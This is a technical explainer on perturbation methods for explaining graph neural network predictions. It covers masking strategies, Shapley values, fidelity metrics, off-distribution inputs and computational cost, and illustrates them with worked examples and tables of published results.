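# Explaining graph neural network predictions by perturbation, and what it costs

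## What graph neural networks compute and what an explanation of a prediction is

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, as its input. It predicts something about a node, a pair of nodes or the whole graph. The graph might be a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, or a citation network, with papers as nodes and citations as edges. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 200 GNN designs into one scheme and lists other uses, including social-network analysis, recommendation, reasoning over knowledge graphs and combinatorial optimisation.

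A trained GNN outputs a prediction but no explanation of it. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) presented *GNNExplainer*, which they called the first general method for explaining a trained GNN's predictions, and many more have followed. A large share of them are perturbation methods, which remove or change parts of the graph, run the network again and measure how much the prediction changes. Researchers usually measure the computation a perturbation method needs by counting forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one input.

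### Graphs, features and tasks

Each node has a list of numbers, called its features. Cora, one of the datasets that Akkas used in *GNNShap* (2024), is a network of 2,708 papers whose edges are citations. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words in it, and belongs to one of seven classes. In a molecule, the node features describe the atom, and the edges can also have features, such as the type of bond.

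For a graph with $n$ nodes, the network receives two tables of numbers. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of features per node. Every perturbation in the literature edits $A$, $X$ or both.

Most work on graph neural networks addresses three tasks. In node classification, the network assigns a class to one node, such as a subject area to a paper in Cora. In graph classification, it assigns a class to a whole graph, such as "mutagenic" to a molecule. In link prediction, it estimates whether an edge should exist between two nodes, which a recommender system can use to match a customer with a product.

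### One layer of message passing

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing models for graphs followed a common pattern, now known as message passing. The network keeps a vector $h_v$ for every node $v$. At the start, $h_v^{(0)}$ is simply the node's features. Each layer $l$ then replaces all the vectors at once, in three steps:

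$$m_{uv}^{(l)} = \mathrm{MSG}\big(h_u^{(l-1)},\, h_v^{(l-1)},\, e_{uv}\big)$$

$$M_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{\, m_{uv}^{(l)} : u \in N(v) \,\}\big)$$

$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(h_v^{(l-1)},\, M_v^{(l)}\big)$$

MSG computes a message along each edge from a neighbour $u$ to $v$, using the two nodes' current vectors and any edge features $e_{uv}$. AGG combines the messages from all of $v$'s neighbours, $N(v)$, into one vector. A node's neighbours have no natural order, so AGG must give the same result for any order of messages, as a sum or mean does. UPDATE combines this vector with $v$'s previous vector. Training sets the parameters of these functions, and all nodes share them.

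The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, used in many explanation experiments, is a simple case. Its message is the neighbour's vector divided by $\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}$, where the degree of a node is its number of edges. AGG sums the messages, including the node's own vector. UPDATE multiplies the sum by a learned matrix and sets negative entries to zero. The division complicates explaining a GCN by deleting edges, because if the software recomputes the degrees, deleting one edge also changes the weight of the messages along edges that share a node with it.

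After the last layer, a node classifier turns the node's final vector into class probabilities. In graph classification, a readout function first pools the final vectors of all nodes, for instance by averaging them. A link predictor uses the final vectors of the two nodes that the link would connect.

### Why a prediction depends only on nearby nodes

Suppose that node $t$ has a neighbour $a$, and $a$ has a neighbour $c$ that is not a neighbour of $t$. In the first layer, $t$ receives $a$'s original features and $a$ receives $c$'s. In the second layer, $t$ receives $a$'s updated vector, which now depends partly on $c$'s features. Information therefore moves one edge per layer, and with $L$ layers nothing more than $L$ edges away from $t$ can affect its vector.

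Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, state this as a theorem about masking. Replace the features of any set of nodes by a neutral value. The final vector of $t$ depends only on which nodes within $L$ steps kept their features, with distances measured along the direction of the edges; what happens to the others makes no difference. (The theorem concerns features. Deleting an edge just outside the $L$-step range of a GCN can still alter the degree of a node at its border, and through it the prediction.)

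The computation graph of a node consists of the nodes and edges whose messages can reach it. Ying and colleagues built their method on the observation that this part of the graph, with its features, fully determines the node's prediction, so an explainer can ignore everything else. For a two-layer network on Cora, which has more than 10,000 edges, Akkas found that the computation graphs of 100 test nodes contained 159 edges on average, with a range from 5 to 298.

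Earlier explainers took all nodes within $L$ steps of $t$ and every edge among them, which gives a larger graph than necessary. In a two-layer network, an edge between two nodes that are both exactly two steps from $t$ can't carry a message to $t$, because the message would need one step to cross the edge and two more to reach $t$. Akkas pruned an average of 78 such edges per node on Cora.

In graph classification, the readout pools every node, so the computation graph is the whole graph. The $L$-step rule also does not hold for some designs. In the scheme of Navuluru and colleagues, a layer can move information only between nodes that have a non-zero entry in its propagation matrix, which need not be the adjacency matrix. APPNP uses powers of the adjacency matrix, so it moves information several steps at once. Graphormer, a graph version of the transformer, connects every node to every other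 through attention. The computation graph of such models can be the entire input, however few layers they have.

### What counts as an explanation

Ying and colleagues define the explanation of a prediction as a small subgraph of the computation graph, together with a small subset of the node features, that matters most for that prediction. In their hypothetical example, a GNN predicts that a person in a social network will play basketball, and the explanation picks out a group of the person's friends who enjoy ball games.

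Other methods report only nodes, only edges or only features. Many of them give each part an importance score, then keep the highest few or all those above some threshold. This produces a hard mask, a list with a 1 for each part in the explanation and a 0 for every other part. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey that also set out the formulas for fidelity and sparsity given below, adds the condition that the parts must be the ones that matter for the model's prediction, whether or not people consider them important. For example, if a network recognises mutagenic molecules by a coincidental pattern in the dataset, a correct explanation of its prediction shows that pattern rather than the chemistry that makes the molecules mutagenic.

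"Matters most" can mean two different things. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, give both as optimisation problems. Write $\Phi(G)$ for the class that the network predicts for graph $G$. A sufficient explanation (they and Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, use the word "factual") is the smallest subgraph that gives the same class when the network sees nothing else:

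$$G_S = \arg\min_{G' \subseteq G,\; \Phi(G') = \Phi(G)} |E(G')|$$

where $|E(G')|$ is the number of edges. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the graph that gives a different class:

$$G^* = \arg\min_{\Phi(G') \neq \Phi(G)} \mathrm{dist}(G, G')$$

The distance is usually the number of edges changed. If the only permitted change is deletion, the explanation is the set of deleted edges.

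Sufficient and counterfactual explanations can differ for the same molecule. In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) show a molecule that a GNN classifies as mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with an NO₂ group attached. A search for a sufficient subgraph returned the nitrobenzene along with some edges from other carbon rings. Including those extra edges doesn't change the prediction, so sufficiency alone gives no reason to drop them. Even the whole graph is sufficient, though it explains nothing. A counterfactual search returned three edges. Cutting them breaks the nitrobenzene and flips the prediction, but a chemist couldn't identify the structure from those edges alone. Tan and colleagues conclude that an explainer should aim for both properties.

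Both definitions are all-or-nothing, but *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) uses graded versions. It measures the degree of sufficiency by perturbing what lies outside the explanation, and the degree of necessity by perturbing the explanation itself. The degree of necessity is 1 when every such perturbation changes the prediction. The paper uses the harmonic mean of the two degrees as a single measure of faithfulness.

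### An example with three edges

A small example makes the differences exact. The graph has edges c→a, a→t and b→t, and $t$ is the target node. An invented rule, rather than a trained GNN, gives $t$ a score of 0.1, plus 0.6 if both c→a and a→t are present, plus 0.2 if b→t is present. The 0.6 term imitates a two-layer GNN, where information from $c$ can reach $t$ only through $a$.

| Edges present | Score |
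|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| c→a | 0.1 |
| a→t | 0.1 |
| b→t | 0.3 |
| c→a, a→t | 0.7 |
| c→a, b→t | 0.3 |
| a→t, b→t | 0.3 |
| c→a, a→t, b→t | 0.9 |

With three edges, eight forward passes are enough to fill in the whole table. Each further edge would double the number.

Suppose a score of 0.5 or more means a positive prediction. The full graph scores 0.9, so its prediction is positive. The smallest sufficient explanation is the pair c→a and a→t, which scores 0.7 on its own. There are two smallest counterfactual explanations, c→a alone and a→t alone, because removing either edge lowers the score to 0.3. The edge b→t adds 0.2 to the score but appears in neither kind of explanation, because no change to it moves the score across 0.5.

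The sufficient pair shares an edge with each of the counterfactual sets because of a duality that *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves for classifiers in general. A minimal sufficient explanation is a minimal set that overlaps every minimal counterfactual explanation, and vice versa. In that paper, a sufficient explanation must guarantee the prediction whatever the remaining features are, which is a stronger requirement than the definition above. The two senses agree in the example because adding an edge never lowers the score.

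Removing edges one at a time from the full graph is the obvious way to put a number on each edge, but it can count a joint effect twice. Removing either c→a or a→t lowers the score by 0.6, and removing b→t lowers it by 0.2. These drops add up to 1.4, although the full graph scores only 0.8 more than the empty one, because the same 0.6 is counted for both c→a and a→t. Adding single edges to the empty graph misses the joint effect altogether, since c→a and a→t each add nothing and b→t adds 0.2. Ying and colleagues point to the same difficulty in real graphs, where an edge may matter only because another path forms a cycle with it.

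### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, avoids the double counting by averaging. The original problem was how to divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a GNN the players are nodes, edges or features, and the payout is the network's output. A coalition $S$ is the set of players left unmasked, and $f(S)$ is the output for that coalition. With $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

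$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the amount that $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average amount that $i$ adds when the players join one by one in random order.

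Three edges can join in six orders. In three of them, c→a comes after a→t and completes the path, adding 0.6. In the other three, it comes before a→t and adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore the average, 0.3. The formula also gives 0.6/6 + 0.6/3 = 0.3, since the weights are 1/6 for the coalition {a→t} and 1/3 for {a→t, b→t}. By the same reasoning, a→t has a value of 0.3. The edge b→t adds 0.2 in every order, so its value is 0.2. The three values sum to 0.8, which is the difference between the values of the full graph and the empty one.

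Muschalik and colleagues list four properties that together only the Shapley value satisfies. The values sum to the output with all players minus the output with none (efficiency). Players that can be swapped without changing the output receive equal values (symmetry), and a player that never changes the output receives zero (the dummy property). The values for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's values (linearity). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used method SHAP, derives the same formula from different requirements. One of them, consistency, requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's value does not fall.

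The same holds when the players are not nodes. *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026), a particle physics application, treats the edges of the computation graph as players, and their values obey the same sum rule.

Two models can have identical Shapley values but different counterfactual explanations, because Shapley values don't show whether players work together. For example, if c→a and a→t each added 0.3 separately and b→t still added 0.2, the Shapley values would again be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing c→a would then leave a score of 0.6, which is still positive, whereas removing it under the original rule flips the prediction.

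### Fidelity and sparsity

Once a method has produced an explanation, researchers need a way to check it against the network. The 2020 survey gives three formulas that most later papers use in some form. For $N$ predictions, let $m_i$ be the hard mask for graph $G_i$, let $G_i^{m_i}$ be the graph with only the explanation kept, and let $G_i^{1-m_i}$ be the graph with the explanation removed. Write $f(\cdot)_{y_i}$ for the probability of the originally predicted class. Then

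$$\text{Fidelity+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\Big)$$

$$\text{Fidelity-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\Big)$$

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \frac{|m_i|}{|M_i|}\Big)$$

where $|m_i|$ is the number of parts in the explanation and $|M_i|$ the number in the graph. A high Fidelity+ means that the prediction suffers when the explanation goes, and a low Fidelity- means that the explanation nearly reproduces the prediction unaided. A second version of the two fidelity formulas counts changes of predicted class instead of changes in probability, and is less sensitive. The three-edge example gives these values:

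| Explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity- | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| c→a | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| b→t | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| c→a, a→t | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| c→a, b→t | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| all three edges | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Judged by Fidelity+ alone, the best two-edge explanation is c→a with b→t, because removing those edges interrupts the long path and removes the short one. But that pair explains the high score poorly, since it scores only 0.3 when kept by itself. Fidelity- ranks c→a with a→t higher by a wide margin. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats Fidelity+ as a measure of necessity and Fidelity- as a measure of sufficiency, and combines them in the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity-. The combined score is 0.69 for c→a with a→t, 0.53 for c→a with b→t, and 0.89 for the whole graph. An explainer that returned its input unchanged would therefore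 score highest, which is why the 2020 survey advises comparing fidelity only between explanations of equal sparsity.

Whichever formula is used, a graph with parts missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output on it may reflect the damage as much as the importance of the missing parts. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) therefore uses fidelity only to compare methods when parts are removed in the same way, not as evidence that an explanation is correct.

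Published Fidelity- scores need some care because papers calculate them differently. Akkas takes the absolute value of each difference, while the 2020 survey keeps the sign. For example, SubgraphX, which searches connected subgraphs for the best one, has a Fidelity- of −0.11 at a sparsity of 0.7 on a dataset of tweets converted into graphs of words. Keeping only the explanation therefore raised the predicted probability on average. This is an excellent score when signs are kept, but taking absolute values would turn it into an error of at least 0.11. Akkas also reports Fidelity- at a sparsity of 0.3, where the explanation contains 70 per cent of the edges, which is a much easier test than the survey's.

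Counterfactual work uses the terms sparsity and fidelity in its own way. *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* (2023) defines sparsity as the share of edges in the $L$-step neighbourhood that remain in the changed graph. Deleting c→a gives a sparsity of two thirds, which matches the table if the deleted edge, rather than the remaining graph, counts as the explanation. The paper defines fidelity as the percentage of nodes whose label stays the same after the change, so lower is better, even though the test removes the explanation.

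## Ways to remove nodes, edges and features from a graph

Computing fidelity or Shapley values requires the network's output with some parts of the graph missing. But a GNN has no way to mark a part as missing, so the explainer has to give it some other complete input. Several inputs are possible, and they can lead to different scores for the same part.

This example uses a two-layer network and the path c→a→t, where $t$ is the target. The table shows six operations an explainer could use to remove $a$ or its link to $t$.

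| Operation | What the network receives | Does information from c still reach t? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the edge a→t | All nodes and features, but one edge fewer | No |
| Delete a and its edges | A smaller graph | No |
| Set a's features to zero | All edges, and a blank node | Yes |
| Replace a's features with the graph's average | All edges, and a node with average features | Yes |
| Halve the messages along a→t | All edges, one of them weakened | Yes, at reduced strength |
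| Delete a→t in one layer only | A different set of edges in each layer | Only if the second layer keeps the edge |

### Deleting edges or nodes

Deleting an edge stops messages from passing along it but leaves both of its nodes in place. In graph classification, a node that has lost all its edges still enters the readout with its own features, so it can still affect the prediction. Deleting the node prevents this, but if the readout takes an average, each remaining node then counts for slightly more.

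SubgraphX, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) presented in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, searches for a good subgraph by deleting nodes. Each step removes one node and all its edges. If this splits the graph into disconnected pieces, SubgraphX keeps only the largest, so a single deletion can remove many other nodes.

SubgraphX uses a different operation to score the subgraphs. It sets the features of the missing nodes to zero and keeps every edge. Yuan and colleagues justify this by arguing that graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure. When the prediction concerns a single node, that node always keeps its features.

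### Changing features and keeping the edges

A node with zeroed features can still pass messages, as *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out. In the path above, $a$ receives $c$'s features in the first layer and forwards them to $t$ in the second, even if its own features are all zero. Zeroing $a$'s features therefore measures the importance of those features, while deleting $a$ also measures the importance of the messages it forwards. That paper calculates fidelity by blocking the messages on the explanation's edges, so its scores are not directly comparable with those Yuan and colleagues published.

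Zero may also be a meaningful feature value, or one that never appeared in the training data. In a citation network whose features record words, a row of zeros describes a paper that contains none of those words. In BA-2motifs, a synthetic dataset that many explanation papers use, every node's features are all 1s, so a model trained on it has never received a zero as a feature value.

In GraphSHAP-IQ, Muschalik and colleagues replace the features of each masked node with the average over the graph's nodes, so a masked atom gets the average features of the atoms in its molecule. They prefer this to extracting the unmasked nodes as a separate graph, because GNNs trained on particular structures, such as molecules, perform poorly on isolated subgraphs.

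Replacing a masked node's features with the average fails on BA-2motifs, because all nodes there have identical features and masking changes nothing. Every node would get a Shapley value of zero, although the network must be using the graph's structure to classify the graph. Muschalik and colleagues note that different masking strategies may emphasise different aspects of a GNN, and leave the comparison to future work.

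Other methods mix these operations. According to Kakkad and colleagues, GraphSVX isolates masked nodes and replaces masked features with their expected values. PGM-Explainer randomly perturbs the features of several nodes and records the effect on the prediction, so it does not rely on a single replacement value.

### Weakening edges and masking by layer

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, learns a soft mask that multiplies each message by a weight between 0 and 1. The output changes smoothly with the mask, so gradient descent can improve the mask. But the network receives a weighted graph at every step, while the final explanation is usually a hard mask that keeps only the edges with the highest weights. A good score for the weighted graph doesn't guarantee a good score for the subgraph that remains.

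GraphMask removes edges separately in each layer, dropping those that aren't needed for the prediction. To carry information from node $c$ to node $t$ through $a$, the network needs the edge $c \to a$ only in the first layer and $a \to t$ only in the second. A layer-by-layer mask can keep only those two messages, so it describes the computation in more detail than a mask on the input graph does. But there may be no ordinary input graph that would make the network compute the same thing.

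### How one deletion changes other messages

A GCN divides each message from node $u$ to node $v$ by $\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the nodes' degrees, including a self-loop that carries each node's own vector. Deleting an edge can therefore also change the messages along the remaining edges.

Suppose that $t$ has three neighbours, each with no other neighbour. Counting self-loops, $t$ has degree 4 and each neighbour has degree 2. Each neighbour's message has weight $1/\sqrt{8} = 0.354$, and $t$'s own vector has weight $1/4$. If we delete the edge to one neighbour and recompute the degrees, the degree of $t$ falls to 3. The messages from the two remaining neighbours then have weight $1/\sqrt{6} = 0.408$, about 15 per cent more than before, although nothing about those neighbours has changed. The weight of $t$'s own vector grows by a third, to $1/3$.

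If every node has the single feature 1, the sum at $t$ is 3 × 0.354 + 0.25 = 1.311 before the deletion and 2 × 0.408 + 0.333 = 1.150 after it. The sum falls by 0.161, less than half of the 0.354 that the deleted message contributed, because the other messages grow.

The same side effect can make an irrelevant edge look important. If the neighbour at the other end of the deleted edge has the feature 0, its message contributes nothing, yet deleting the edge raises the sum by 20 per cent, from 0.957 to 1.150. An explainer can avoid this by keeping the original degrees when it deletes an edge, or by masking features instead. Two implementations of the same method could therefore score the same edge differently just because one of them recomputes the degrees.

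### Off-distribution inputs

Even if the other messages stay the same, the altered graph may be unlike anything in the training data (an off-distribution input), so a drop in the score does not necessarily mean that the removed part was important.

The problem is likely to be worse for molecules than for citation networks, which remain plausible after losing one citation. The molecules in the version of MUTAG that Yuan and colleagues used have about 20 bonds on average. The NO₂ group that should explain many of the mutagenic ones has two, so if a test keeps only the explanation, the network has to classify a graph made of those two bonds.

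In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect for soft masks. They trained a GCN on unmodified graphs from BA-2motifs, where each graph is a random base graph joined to either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle, and the network has to tell which. When they then varied the edge weights, accuracy stayed high only if all weights were near 1. In one example, the network misclassified a graph after they set the weights of the house or cycle to 0.9 and those of the base graph to 0.3. These weights are close to those of a good soft mask, since they keep the decisive part almost intact.

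Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give a definition of a good explanation that involves no cut graphs. Let $\Psi(G)$ be the explanation of graph $G$, and $\hat{Y}$ the network's prediction. The explanation must satisfy

$$I\big(\hat{Y};\, G \mid \mathbb{1}_{\Psi(G)}\big) \le \zeta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,|E_{\Psi(G)}| \le s$$

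where $I$ is mutual information, $\zeta$ is a small number and $s$ limits the average number of edges in the explanation. The first condition concerns all the graphs in the data distribution that contain the explanation. Among these, the rest of the graph should tell us almost nothing more about the prediction. Nobody can calculate this directly for realistic data, because there are far too many possible graphs, so researchers use fidelity as a substitute.

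The substitute works only if the network gives sensible outputs on the explanation alone and on the graph without it. Training doesn't ensure this, because a network with a low error rate is reliable on typical graphs, but many explanations could never occur as graphs by themselves.

Deletion scores correctly describe the network's output for the altered graph, which is enough for someone who wants to know whether cutting a particular link would change a prediction. Using them to infer how the network handled the intact graph is harder to justify.

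(Some work uses "out-of-distribution" in another sense. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, mean complete graphs that differ from the training set, such as heavier molecules.)

### Robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues propose to delete only a few edges at a time. Let $S$ be the explanation, and let $E_\alpha$ select each edge of a subgraph with probability $\alpha$. Their robust versions of the two fidelity measures are

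$$\text{Fidelity+}_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f(G - E_{\alpha_1}(S))_y\big]$$

$$\text{Fidelity-}_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f(S + E_{\alpha_2}(G - S))_y\big]$$

The experiments used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so the first measure deletes about 10 per cent of the explanation and the second deletes about 10 per cent of everything else. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives ordinary fidelity. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ removes nothing from the graph, so both measures are always zero. Each score was averaged over 50 random selections, so it needs about 50 forward passes on altered graphs, compared with one for ordinary fidelity.

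The measures were tested on datasets with a known correct explanation, which was gradually damaged by deleting some of its edges and adding wrong ones. A good measure's score should worsen steadily as the damage increases, so the ideal rank correlation between Fidelity+ and the amount of damage is −1. The table gives the results for a GCN and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), another common type of GNN.

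| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

Ordinary Fidelity+ was close to useless in four of the eight cases, and the robust version was nearly perfect in seven. In the eighth, the GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order, which a user could not have detected without knowing the correct explanation. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalised poorly on that task.

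Zheng and colleagues calculated the near-perfect correlations separately for each proportion of added edges, because neither version of fidelity penalises an explanation for being too large. The results therefore show that robust fidelity detects missing correct edges, but not that it detects superfluous ones.

Robust fidelity can also change the ranking of explanations when there is no distribution problem. In the three-edge example, ordinary Fidelity+ was 0.8 for c→a with b→t and 0.6 for c→a with a→t. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the robust scores are 0.080 and 0.114, so the order reverses. The new order is better here, since c→a and a→t form the path that produces most of the score. But the order reverses because a measure that rarely deletes two edges together is close to a sum of single-edge effects, so it counts the joint effect of the path twice.

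Redundant parts have the opposite problem. Suppose either of two edges is enough to add 0.6 to a score. Deleting both lowers the score by 0.6, but deleting only one doesn't change it. Ordinary Fidelity+ for the pair is 0.6, whereas the robust version is 0.006, because it deletes both edges only once in a hundred draws. A molecule with two NO₂ groups could produce this pattern.

### Retraining the network on altered graphs

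Another remedy is to train a network on inputs with parts removed, so that such inputs no longer differ from its training data. ROAR, an earlier method for images, removes the parts that an explainer marks as important and trains a new network on what is left. This requires a new network for every explainer. It can also leak information, since the pattern of removed parts may reveal the class.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids the leak by fine-tuning one copy of the network on inputs with random parts missing and using that copy to judge all explainers. It also addresses two weaknesses of robust fidelity. A network may be unreliable even after a small deletion, and a fixed share of a large explanation is still a large deletion. F-Fidelity therefore never removes more than the share of the input that was missing during fine-tuning. If that share is 10 per cent, an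 input with 100 parts never loses more than 10, whether the explanation has 15 parts or 80. F-Fidelity recovered the correct ranking of deliberately damaged explainers better than earlier measures did, but the experiments covered images, time series and text, not graphs.

For knowledge graphs, *RAW-Explainer* (2025) trains a separate evaluator on graphs with randomly deleted edges. Edges farther from the entities in the query are more likely to be deleted, because useful explanations tend to lie close to those entities.

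Chen, Ni and colleagues use retraining to produce explanations as well as to judge them. Their method, STORE, runs an existing explainer, then trains a surrogate GNN on the original graphs together with weighted copies, in which the explanation's edges tend to have higher weights than the other edges. The explainer then runs again on the surrogate, and the cycle repeats up to about three times.

AUC measures accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen edge of the known correct explanation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other edge, so guessing gives 0.5. STORE raised the AUC on MUTAG from 0.533 to 0.774 for PGExplainer, which trains one neural network to predict the importance of edges in any graph. For GNNExplainer, STORE raised the AUC on MUTAG only from 0.707 to 0.720, and slightly lowered it on Benzene, another molecular dataset.

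The main objection to retraining is that the explanation then describes a different network. Chen, Ni and colleagues prove that the original and the surrogate share the same explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and each graph has a single, stable correct explanation. But their results on MUTAG show how the two networks can differ. The original GCN stayed accurate when the edges of the known explanation had low weights and the other edges had high ones, so it may have been relying on background patterns. The surrogate relied more on the known explanation, so an explanation of the surrogate could miss those patterns. A higher AUC doesn't show that an explanation fits the original network, because it measures agreement with the known chemistry.

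### Proxy graphs and diffusion

An explainer can also leave the network unchanged and complete the explanation so that it looks like a normal graph again. *MixupExplainer* (2023) does this by joining the explanation to a randomly sampled base graph. Chen, Zhang and colleagues object in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) that this treats the explanation and its surroundings as independent, which is often false for real graphs.

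ProxyExplainer instead generates surroundings for the explanation subgraph. One neural network reconstructs the explanation, and a second produces a random variation on the rest of the original graph. Adding their outputs gives the proxy graph, which the GNN classifies in place of the bare explanation. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to make proxies resemble the original graphs, and the explainer, which learns to choose subgraphs whose proxies keep the right class.

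The proxies are more realistic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how far apart two collections of graphs were by adding their distances in degree, clustering and spectrum. On MUTAG, the distance from the original molecules was 0.317 for the proxies, 0.813 for PGExplainer's explanations and 1.032 for the correct explanations alone.

But a realistic proxy can make a poor explanation look good. If the explainer misses the decisive part of a graph, that part stays in the rest of the graph, and the generator may well reproduce it. The proxy then gets the right class for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The method's objective requires a proxy to contain about as much information about the class as the explanation does, but the generator's training loss doesn't check this directly.

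Diffusion models, which learn to rebuild data from corrupted copies, are another way to generate realistic graphs. D4Explainer is the best-known example for GNNs. Chen, Ni and colleagues consider these methods mainly useful for counterfactual explanations and for explaining a model's general behaviour, and note that they don't address the mismatch between weighted and unweighted graphs.

ProxyExplainer's reported accuracy has not held up well. In the 2024 paper, it had the highest AUC on all six datasets. Chen, Ni and colleagues retested it for the STORE paper, which has the same lead author, and trained a new GNN for each of ten random seeds. They say earlier work typically trained one GNN and varied only the explainer's seed.

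| Dataset | ProxyExplainer, 2024 | ProxyExplainer, 2025 | PGExplainer, 2024 | PGExplainer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.977 | 0.614 | 0.832 | 0.533 |
| Benzene | 0.845 | 0.584 | 0.793 | 0.541 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.934 | 0.678 | 0.660 | 0.778 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.758 | 0.718 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.935 | 0.729 | 0.734 | 0.672 |

In the later test, ProxyExplainer beat PGExplainer, which does not correct for off-distribution inputs, on only three of the five datasets. ProxyExplainer's standard deviation on MUTAG rose from 0.009 to 0.232. Other settings may have differed between the two papers, but such a wide spread suggests that the benefit of proxy graphs depends heavily on the trained network being explained.

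## Why the number of subgraphs makes perturbation expensive

The time it takes to explain a set of predictions by perturbation is the product of three factors:

$$\text{total time} = N \times P \times T$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions to explain, $P$ is the number of forward passes per prediction and $T$ is the time per pass. If a pass takes one millisecond, explaining the predicted class of every paper in Cora with 10,000 passes each would take 2,708 × 10,000 × 0.001 seconds, or about seven and a half hours. Making any one factor ten times smaller would cut this to about 45 minutes. But only $P$ can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so most methods concentrate on reducing it.

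### Which factor each kind of method reduces

Amortised explainers, such as PGExplainer, help when $N$ is large. They train once on many predictions and then explain each new one in a single fast step, whereas GNNExplainer and SubgraphX start afresh for every prediction. In *EiG-Search*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured 977 seconds to train PGExplainer on Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, and 0.03 seconds for each explanation afterwards. GNNExplainer took 1.44 seconds per explanation with no training, so PGExplainer takes less total time only after about 700 predictions.

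Several families of methods reduce $P$. LIME and SHAP run the network on a random sample of coalitions. GNNExplainer improves a soft mask step by step (200 steps in Akkas's experiments), and SubgraphX searches only connected subgraphs. GraphSHAP-IQ uses the structure of the network to avoid evaluating every coalition. Gradient methods need little more than one forward and one backward pass.

The third factor, $T$, depends on the size of the graph that the network processes. For common designs, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, give the time for one pass as

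$$O\big(L\,|E|\,F + L\,|V|\,F^2\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $|E|$ the number of edges, $|V|$ the number of nodes and $F$ the number of features per node. The first term covers the messages and the second the multiplication of each node's vector by a learned matrix. Running the network only on the computation graph shrinks both terms. An explainer can also combine many perturbed graphs into one large graph and process them together, which made predictions about ten times faster for Akkas.

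### Counting the subsets

A computation graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ subsets of edges. The table uses the edge counts that Akkas reports for a two-layer network and 100 test nodes in each dataset.

| Dataset | Average edges | Subsets at the average | Most edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 25 | $3 \times 10^{7}$ | 262 |
| Cora | 159 | $7 \times 10^{47}$ | 298 |
| PubMed | 245 | $6 \times 10^{73}$ | 1,106 |
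| Coauthor-Physics | 429 | $1 \times 10^{129}$ | 10,530 |
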